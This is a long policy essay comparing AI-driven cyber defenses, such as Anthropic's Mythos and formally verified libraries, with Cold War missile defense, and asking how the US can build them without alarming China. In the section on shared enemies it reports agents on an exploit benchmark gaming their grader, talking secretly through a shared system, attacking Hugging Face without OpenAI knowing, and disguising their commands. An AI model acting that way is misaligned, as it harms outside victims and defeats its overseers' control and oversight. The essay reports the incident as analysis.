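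The next most common complaint is that China is excluded from access to Mythos, and this is the complaint most directly about American policy. It is separate from the fear of attack, because giving China access would not stop the NSA from using Mythos. Access would help Chinese companies find their own flaws first, but it would also give Chinese hackers a better tool. China's complaint about exposure follows largely from its exclusion, and would matter less if maintainers fixed flaws faster.

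The fourth grievance, which is closest to the Cold War objection to defending cities, is missing, though Chinese media had opportunities to raise it. The IT之家 report described without complaint how CISA was scanning government software for flaws that foreign spies could use. 赵's *数小时揪出美情报系统漏洞！Anthropic的“Mythos”模型展现强大网络攻防能力* relayed the news that Mythos had found flaws in highly classified American systems within hours, but treated it mainly as a story about the model's power and Anthropic's quarrels with the Trump administration.

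This silence is weak evidence, because Beijing routinely denies hacking other countries and so could hardly complain that American repairs were closing the holes its hackers used. Its officials came closest to an admission in 2024, when they made ambiguous remarks about Volt Typhoon. Even officials speaking anonymously to a reporter would have good reason to avoid the subject.

Public sources would probably miss other worries. Chinese intelligence may be saving software flaws to exploit in a crisis and may fear that Mythos will find them. It may also have detected American agencies using Mythos against Chinese networks and said nothing, because an accusation would reveal what it can detect. Chen's failure to allege an attack is therefore poor evidence that none took place.

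China's behavior might reveal more than its statements, for example if its hackers began using their access to American infrastructure before they lost it, or rushed to find new ways in. Martin said in mid-September that reports of software flaws had reached record levels but that nobody had yet observed a matching rise in cyberattacks. This is somewhat reassuring, although the most worrying intrusions are quiet and may go undiscovered for years. China may also have lost little access so far, because a flaw stays open at each power company or waterworks until programmers write a repair and the utility installs it.

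## Where does the nuclear analogy break down?

Chinese officials have complained that Mythos could help someone attack China and that China cannot use it, but not that American systems are getting safer. Self-interest may explain why they haven't objected to the last, but defenses against AI also differ from interceptors and shelters in ways that should affect how much they alarm a rival.

| Difference | Effect on a rival's alarm | Evidence |
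|---|---|---|
| Threats from outside the rivalry | Less | Strong that the threats exist, thin on whether rivals find them reassuring |
| Shared benefit | Less, where both sides use the same software | Good for open-source software, though most reported flaws remain open |
| Dual use | More | Strong for tools that find flaws; does not apply to repairs or backups |
| Everyday value and private builders | Less, unless the rival thinks the government directs the companies | Moderate |
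| Poor visibility | Could go either way | Good that software is hard to inspect, little on how rivals react |
| Fast pace and uncertain costs | Could go either way | Mixed |

### Enemies both sides share

No government ordered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI preparing it.

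OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden "flag." Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents discovered they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

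Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the grader would read their records and reject a flag obtained this way, so about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get around.

OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype the company did not intend to release, so rules about who may buy a model would not have prevented it.

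Any country whose companies test such agents could have a similar accident, and the victim could be in any country. Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face. Defending against these shared dangers therefore reveals little about a government's intentions, and should alarm a rival less than defending against that rival's missiles would.

American governments also cited third parties to justify missile defenses, naming China for Sentinel and later North Korea and Iran for the interceptors in Alaska and California. Moscow seems to have accepted the explanation for Sentinel at the time, but despite the later explanation, Russia abandoned START II and built weapons to get past interceptors. An interceptor that can stop a North Korean missile might also stop a Russian one, and the interceptors did not benefit Russia, which had little to fear from North Korea.

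China has more reason to accept the explanation for AI defenses than the one for missile defenses, because it faces the same criminals and the same risk of losing control of AI agents. But defenses built against these threats can also protect against China. For example, a utility that installs backups to guard against extortionists will also recover faster from a Chinese attack.

Uncontrolled AI also creates a danger that North Korean missiles did not, because a government could mistake an AI's attack for a rival state's. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have taken the attack for American sabotage. OpenAI could not have warned anyone, because it did not know about the attack.

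### Repairs that cross borders

An interceptor that protects Chicago does nothing for Moscow. A repair to open-source software, which anyone may use and copy, protects whoever installs it.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that many programs share. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that standard defenses are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs. Programmers often test a library by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, which fuzzing can never do.

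EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 existing tests into mathematical statements, each asserting that a program would finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a separate program called Rocq checked them. Such work has historically taken experts years, but this project took a few weeks.

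The proofs cover only particular parts of each library, running on a simplified model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, and most computers use other processors. The repairs made along the way may matter more for now, because corrected source code usually helps on any machine. The Russian site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic bars Russian companies from using Claude, but once a library's maintainers release a repair, Russians can install it like anyone else.

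A public repair also closes the hole to every country's hackers. If both the NSA and Chinese intelligence had been using the libexpat flaw, neither could use it against systems where the new version was installed. In this respect, publishing a repair is more like mutual disarmament than building a shield.

So far, this benefit is modest. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models find. By November 2 it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12 percent. In late May they had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6 percent, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. (Anthropic's count is higher than the 217 fixes in outside reporting, perhaps because maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing a notice.)

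The benefit is also shared less evenly when one company owns the software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the large American firms that got early access to Mythos with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic excludes. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. Chinese customers of Microsoft or Cisco can install the resulting fixes, but Huawei and Lenovo had to search their own products with weaker models. On a test of developing working attacks, Mythos scored 57.2 and a leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, scored 21.4.

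Mosk did find some indirect help for firms without access. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, moved away from products that Mythos was already searching. Those who had worked only on these products reported about two and a half times as many flaws as before in code from other non-Chinese companies. They also reported more in Chinese products, but that result comes from very few researchers.

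*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to the best AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defense, and that the supplier can revoke that access. This points to a difference between sharing a tool and sharing a repair. Washington showed in June that it could cut off foreign users of Mythos overnight, but it cannot take back a repair that a Chinese hospital has already installed.

### Tools that can attack

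The strongest reason to think that some AI defenses are more provocative than anything in the civil defense debate is that they can also be used to attack. A tool that finds flaws so they can be repaired can also find flaws to exploit, whereas a shelter cannot attack anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on AI defenses may also speed up the development of offensive abilities and change the balance between attackers and defenders in unpredictable ways.

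Some researchers want defenders to develop offensive skills. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, so an attacker can profit even if nearly every attempt fails. Defenders would need agents that can find the same vulnerabilities first. That may be good advice, but a rival could hardly tell such a program from preparation for an attack.

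Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more hopeful precedent in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For years, fuzzing tools have been far better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws, and anyone can download them. Yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do.

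But this history depended on both sides having the tools. A Chinese security company cannot use Mythos to protect its customers the way it can use a free fuzzing program.

More disclosure could also have helped attackers, because many users are slow to install patches. Mosk found no sign of this in the first months. For firms with access, the share of product flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication had been 1.4 percent, and it fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The number exploited did not change relative to other large firms outside China. Mosk considers the decline only suggestive, because just 13 firms had access. A Chinese planner also could not infer from the decline what the NSA does with Mythos.

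The planner might worry more about unpublished flaws. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or not worth fixing, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws remain unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity. An American company therefore holds a list of unrepaired flaws in software that China uses, even if it intends to get them all fixed.

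The objection applies to the tools and the list, but not to most of what they produce. A patch, a backup or a finished proof helps an attacker very little, although Anthropic also published specifications for programs that Claude failed to prove safe, and an attacker might look at those programs first. In biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Masks and indoor air cleaning cannot add to that advantage, but research on how a dangerous germ spreads could.

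### Protection that pays in peacetime

A fallout shelter is mostly useless unless war comes, whereas secure software saves money in peacetime by preventing theft, and clean indoor air prevents ordinary flu. This is a difference of degree, since Drell supported American shelters partly as protection against hurricanes and reactor accidents, but it affects what a rival can infer. In Quek's model, shelters make a threat more believable because the country recovers part of their cost only if it fights. A bank recovers the cost of better software through fewer thefts whether or not its country goes to war. Those savings do not make war more attractive, though any extra protection during a war still might.

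Companies also build much of this protection for their own reasons. Microsoft would want fewer flaws in Windows even if the United States had no enemies. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers is company policy, and it took effect seven months before the company announced Mythos.

A rival may not believe that the companies act independently. As Mosk explains, China requires companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days and forbids them to share the details with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. A Chinese official used to these rules might assume that Washington sees everything Anthropic finds. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards before the government restricted the model in June. Such close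 dealings would seem to confirm that assumption.

Private builders also leave gaps. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and these lack Microsoft's money and programmers. Public programs to protect them could look more like mobilization, particularly when officials talk about a wartime footing. But the Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget. A government planning to start a war and survive the retaliation would probably not cut funding for the agency that helps protect water systems from hackers. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar argument about the Soviets and the ABM Treaty.

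### What a rival can see

Radars and missile launchers are large and take years to build, so each superpower could count the other's from satellites. The ABM Treaty depended on this. Software security is much harder to measure. Mosk could study 176,384 flaws because companies and researchers had published them, but nobody knows how many remain. A sudden rise in published flaws might mean that software is becoming safer, or only that it was worse than people had thought. The public record also doesn't show whether users have installed the fixes.

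To make its own work easier to check, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, and reveals the details later. It had published 7,349 fingerprints by early November. Outsiders can confirm that the details match the original record once they are revealed. But they cannot detect flaws left out of the record, and an intelligence agency would leave out any it was saving for a war.

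Even people with privileged access can struggle to see what an AI system has done. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood's investigators more than a thousand complete records from the Hugging Face attack. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents were often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated, the attacking agents had successfully disguised some of their commands. A foreign intelligence service would have had far less information than these investigators did.

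Poor visibility could reduce alarm, since a rival does not respond to a repair it never notices. But it could also encourage planners to assume the worst. American analysts could photograph the Soviet sites near Tallinn and still feared that the anti-aircraft missiles there were a national missile defense. A Chinese analyst judging the security of American power companies has no such photographs. Public evidence does not show which reaction is more common, partly because governments rarely disclose what they believe about each other's networks.

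### Changes within months

A new missile can take ten years to deploy, so a country that waits to see whether a rival's defense works may respond too late. Advantages in AI don't last as long. Mosk reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to nine months. China has less reason to answer one American model with a large military program, because its own companies may match the model before the program produces anything.

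But the Americans keep releasing new models too, and each one can open a new gap. A rival might also fear that the leader will use an advantage before it disappears.

McNamara could estimate how many dollars of missiles would cancel a dollar of defense, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) argues that an attacker needs only one serious flaw while a defender has to fix them all, but also that an attack usually takes several steps and the defender can catch the attacker at any of them. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the teams' AI systems together found 77 percent of the flaws that organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code, but fixed only 61 percent.

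In Mosk's data, only 2.4 percent of the flaws that the American firms with access had published between January 2024 and March 2026 had publicly recorded attacks by late October 2026. This burdens defenders, who can rarely know in advance which flaws will be attacked.

Experiments do not show that attackers must win. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. The results showed no statistically significant difference between attackers and defenders when a defense counted as successful only if the computer's services kept running. The sides may have been evenly matched, or the experiment may have been too small to show a difference. Either way, contests on practice machines leave out constraints that real defenders face, such as a hospital's inability to shut down old equipment for repairs.

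Proofs could change these costs more than faster patching would. An attacker can overwhelm interceptors by firing more missiles, but repeated attempts won't crash a program that has been proven not to crash. If proofs became cheap enough to cover most important software, defenders might gain an advantage that missile defenses never came close to providing. Attackers could still use stolen passwords, exploit careless employees, and target anything the proofs left out.

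How alarmed a rival should be depends partly on whether attack or defense costs less. If attack stays cheap, China can replace the access it loses when the United States repairs its systems, so it loses little overall. If defense becomes cheap, China could lose its cyber leverage permanently, though it could use the same methods to protect itself. The worrying case is a long period in which only one country can afford good defenses.

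### What carries over

Neither superpower seems to have considered Switzerland's shelters threatening. The Soviet civil defense program had already been large for years when Americans grew more alarmed about it in the mid-1970s, as Soviet missiles became accurate enough to threaten American silos. Sparta's allies likewise worried about the walls of Athens because Athens also had a strong navy.

Dual use makes this combination more likely in AI than it was with shelters, because the country with the best tools for repairing its own networks is likely to have the best tools for breaking into others. The United States comes closest to having both today. Its largest software firms have had better AI help than their Chinese competitors, and the NSA has used the same model. Chinese nuclear weapons still limit what Washington could gain from this advantage, and Chinese models may soon narrow it.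 But Beijing would have reason to worry if American utilities became very hard to attack while Chinese utilities remained easy targets, even if every American repair had begun as a precaution against criminals.

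## Can a state build defenses without alarming its rivals?

The United States could try to ease such a worry by sharing its defenses, accepting limits and inspections, binding itself not to exploit an advantage, building at an unthreatening pace, or explaining itself. A rival learns very little from any of these gestures if an aggressive government could make it with little sacrifice, because peaceful and aggressive governments alike would then make it. Such a gesture may still be worth making if it leaves the rival better protected or the United States less able to attack.

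### Reagan's offer to share missile defenses

Within days of announcing SDI in March 1983, Reagan suggested that a future president might offer the same defense to the Soviets. He repeated the idea in a 1984 campaign debate, where his opponent, Walter Mondale, objected to handing over advanced American technology. In July 1986 Reagan proposed a version of it in a letter to Gorbachev. Both countries would limit themselves to research, development and testing through 1991. After that, a country that wanted to deploy a defense would have to propose a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of negotiation failed, it could deploy on six months' notice.

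Gorbachev did not believe the offer. At Reykjavik that October, he told Reagan that the Americans would not even share oil equipment or milking machines, and that sharing SDI would be a "second American revolution." Reagan answered that he would give up the program if he thought its benefits would not be shared. Gorbachev also asked why anyone would need a defense once ballistic missiles were gone. Reagan compared the defense to the gas masks that countries kept after banning poison gas.

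Reagan seems to have been sincere in offering to share the system, but Gorbachev had good reason to doubt him. The offer required nothing of the United States in 1986. A different president would have to honor it, once the country had a working defense and less need for Soviet goodwill, so even an aggressive government would have been willing to make the same promise. Some of Reagan's officials disliked the idea too. Kenneth Adelman, his arms control director, warned him that if Soviet engineers understood the system, they could more easily find ways around it.

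### Sharing repairs and tools

A repair to open-source software avoids most of these problems, because it arrives immediately, the recipient can read the changed code, and no later president can take it back. But an aggressive government could publish most of the flaws it found and keep the most useful ones. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say whether it had used them first. An agency that knew of 1,000 flaws and needed 20 for an attack could report the other 980 and still carry out the attack.

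A rival with good tools could partly check whether a state is hiding software flaws it has found. Suppose Chinese researchers found 200 flaws in widely used software, then learned that Americans had already reported 190 of them. The Americans might have missed the other ten or might be saving them, so they could be hiding at most about 5 percent of the flaws that Chinese tools can find. The check would get better as Chinese models improved, but it would not cover flaws that only American models can find, which China has most reason to fear.

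Giving Chinese defenders access to Mythos itself would help them more, but Chinese hackers could use it too. Anthropic could instead run the model and send back only repairs, much as it already does for some business customers. Chinese officials would then have to show an American company the code that runs their power grid, including its flaws. A service in a third country, with staff both governments accepted, might be easier to trust. An aggressive United States would be reluctant to offer such a service, because the repairs would close security holes it hoped to use.

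Current American policy makes such an offer hard to imagine. Three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Gorbachev's remark about milking machines applies here too, because a government that won't sell China its best chips would have trouble convincing Beijing that it meant to share its best defenses.

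### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A rival doesn't have to trust a state to keep to a limit if it can check for itself. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward. This one was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

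The Reagan administration raised concerns about the radar in the joint commission that handled complaints under the treaty, and by 1985 it was publicly calling the radar a violation. Some American officials feared it was part of a nationwide missile defense. The Soviets complained in turn about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 they let three American congressmen and a group of experts walk through the unfinished station. The visitors thought it was poorly suited to guiding interceptors in a war. Construction stopped soon afterward. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviets then tore it down.

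Later evidence from Soviet records suggests that planners wanted an ordinary early-warning radar and put it inland because building in the far north would have cost more. The fear that the radar was meant for a national missile defense was therefore probably mistaken, although the radar did violate the treaty.

The treaty restricted where a radar could be and which way it could face, because satellites can see both. A rule about the radar's purpose would have been unenforceable. The Americans found the violation years before the radar could have operated, so they had time to respond without hurrying. But the dispute took six years to settle, and it ended under a Soviet leader who wanted better relations.

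### What inspectors could count

For AI, the closest equivalents to large radars are chip factories and data centers. In *Part III* of a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of these facilities and of the most powerful chips. Each chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had been used for. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices.

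If inspectors test a share p of the devices and a cheater has altered n of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Testing one device in a thousand would catch at least one of 1,000 altered devices 63 percent of the time, but at least one of 100 only about 10 percent of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a secret project to train a large model, which needs many chips, than at preventing the theft of a finished model, which might need only one.

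Each government would also worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the processor's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in each device, one made by each side, and locking the device if the processors disagree. They think this might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price, which seems cheap if it works. But Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might need several more years of development.

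Counting chips also would not show what an AI system is for, since the same data center can be used to write patches or plan attacks. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to verify that the AI systems it knew about were harmless and that no secret ones existed. Satellites and a chip registry would help it search for secret systems. Verifying that a known system is harmless is harder, particularly if its owner wants to hide how it works.

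Few people would want a treaty that limited software repairs or hospital generators. Limits make more sense for interceptors and perhaps for the largest AI training projects. Interceptors are the easiest to check, especially when thousands of them are in orbit.

### Promises when the prize is domination

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not engage in "trampling," their term for using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten rivals' survival. A public promise works only if someone can punish the United States for breaking it. American voters might not punish a president who gained by breaking a promise to a rival, and foreign governments could do little to a country that already dominated them.

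Spending money to look peaceful fails for a different reason. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 1,000, and compare what it gets under several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Result if it dominates its rivals | Result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1,000 | 0 |
| Spends 100 that it can never recover | 900 | −100 |
| Forfeits 100 if it breaks its promise | 900 | 0 |
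| Forfeits 1,200 if it breaks its promise | −200 | 0 |

Money already spent lowers both results equally, so domination is still better by 1,000. A penalty for breaking the promise changes the choice only if it is at least as large as the prize. In the game that Patell and Guest analyze, an aggressive government could make the same commitment as a peaceful one, but a large enough penalty would keep it from attacking. The rival would then be safe without knowing which kind of government it faced.

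A penalty that large is difficult to find. AI might make a country so rich that sums which look enormous today would seem trivial. The officials who made the promise might also leave office.

### Escrow and active shields

To create a real penalty, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place valuable assets in escrow. An independent third party would hold the assets and return them only if the United States kept its word. The United States would therefore recover its assets by holding back, whereas the owner of bomb shelters recovers some of their cost by fighting.

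If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips, which could stay abroad indefinitely while Americans used them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. A powerful aggressor might try to take them by force, but it would have to move against the host and its own rival at the same time.

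The penalty would also depend on how many chips the United States kept at home. If only a tenth of its computing power were abroad, losing it might matter little to a country about to dominate the world. Losing most of it would be a large penalty, but putting that much abroad would let the host country do serious damage to the American economy.

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, which are weapons built so that they can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest think rivals would need proof that nobody could remove this restriction, and that such weapons made up a large enough part of the arsenal, since the owner could otherwise attack with the rest. The sensors that detect an attack would also have to resist deception by both sides, because the owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked.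 A weapon that cannot work inside another country's borders would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own location.

The Cold War debate also suggests that a defense can alarm rivals even if it fires only at incoming missiles, because those missiles may be retaliation for its owner's first strike. To reassure a rival, an active shield would have to detect who started the war and shut down if its owner did. Few governments would buy such a system, and few rivals would believe that it would shut down.

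Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would now give up so much sovereignty, and far from obvious that it should. They also discuss more ordinary measures, such as requiring Congress to approve a first strike, or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. No single measure would be enough, and some could backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

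They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what will happen. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 50 percent chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would use that advantage to threaten China's survival. The combined risk would be 10 percent. If Chinese leaders would go to war only over a risk above 8 percent, persuading them to lower their 40 percent estimate to 30 percent would bring the combined risk below that threshold, to 7.5 percent. Modest measures could therefore help even if an aggressive government could imitate some of them.

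### Timing and pairing

The warning signs on the KGB's list were mostly sudden changes, so a government can avoid some alarm by building steadily in peacetime. From the 1960s, Swiss law required shelters in new houses, so their number grew with the housing stock rather than with international tension. A government could similarly replace old control systems at waterworks on a published schedule.

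An aggressive government could also build defenses steadily, so steady building is poor evidence of good intentions. But it keeps ordinary work from looking like the last step before a war. Announcing drills in advance reassures rivals more, because it makes the drills less useful as cover for an attack. A 1986 agreement reached in Stockholm required the United States, the Soviet Union and European countries to announce large military exercises in Europe at least 42 days ahead. Governments could also give advance notice of national drills in which utilities practice working without computers.

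A frightened rival is least likely to attack before the defenses are finished if the state starts building them early, while the two countries' AI is about equally good and the rival still trusts its nuclear forces. Waiting for a crisis is worse, because the rival then sees both a sudden change and a deadline for attacking.

Limiting offensive forces while building defenses is much harder for an aggressor to imitate. In the earlier example, country A's first strike destroyed 80 percent of B's 1,000 warheads, and its interceptors stopped 180 of the remaining 200. If A scrapped half its warheads and could therefore destroy only 40 percent of B's, 600 would survive and 420 would get through, so a first strike would again be suicidal even if A kept its interceptors.

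A would give up some security in return. If B struck first and destroyed 80 percent of A's remaining 500 warheads, A would have 100 left to retaliate with instead of 200. A could compensate by putting the 500 warheads on submarines. Reagan's proposal also combined defenses with the elimination of ballistic missiles. The elimination was the more reassuring half because the Soviets could have observed it.

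The equivalent in cyberspace would be for a state to secure its own power grid while withdrawing its hackers from its rival's. The withdrawal would be difficult to verify, because failing to find an intruder doesn't prove that none is there. A government can more convincingly show that it is limiting its missile interceptors while improving civil protection.

### The channel for AI incidents

During Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on September 25, 2026, China and the United States agreed on a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and on "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The next exchange would take place by November according to the White House, and "in November" according to the Chinese statement.

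Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the U.S. and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement called it AI. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI safety channel or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

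In a New York speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

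Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to major operations, which leaves much room for disagreement about what the agreement covers. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. It is not publicly clear whether the incident channel is working yet.

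An aggressive government would lose almost nothing by joining such a channel, so China's and America's willingness to do so reveals little about their intentions. The channel is useful because it can prevent mistakes. In June 1967, after an attack on the American intelligence ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, the Soviets could see American aircraft flying toward the ship but could not tell what their orders were. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship, not to join the war between Israel and its neighbors.

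A warning about AI would be harder to check. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Washington could say they had escaped from a test, but it would say the same if it had sent them. Beijing would have more reason to believe a warning that arrived before it discovered the break-in and came with records its own experts could examine. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The governments would also need companies that notice incidents quickly, as OpenAI failed to do in July.
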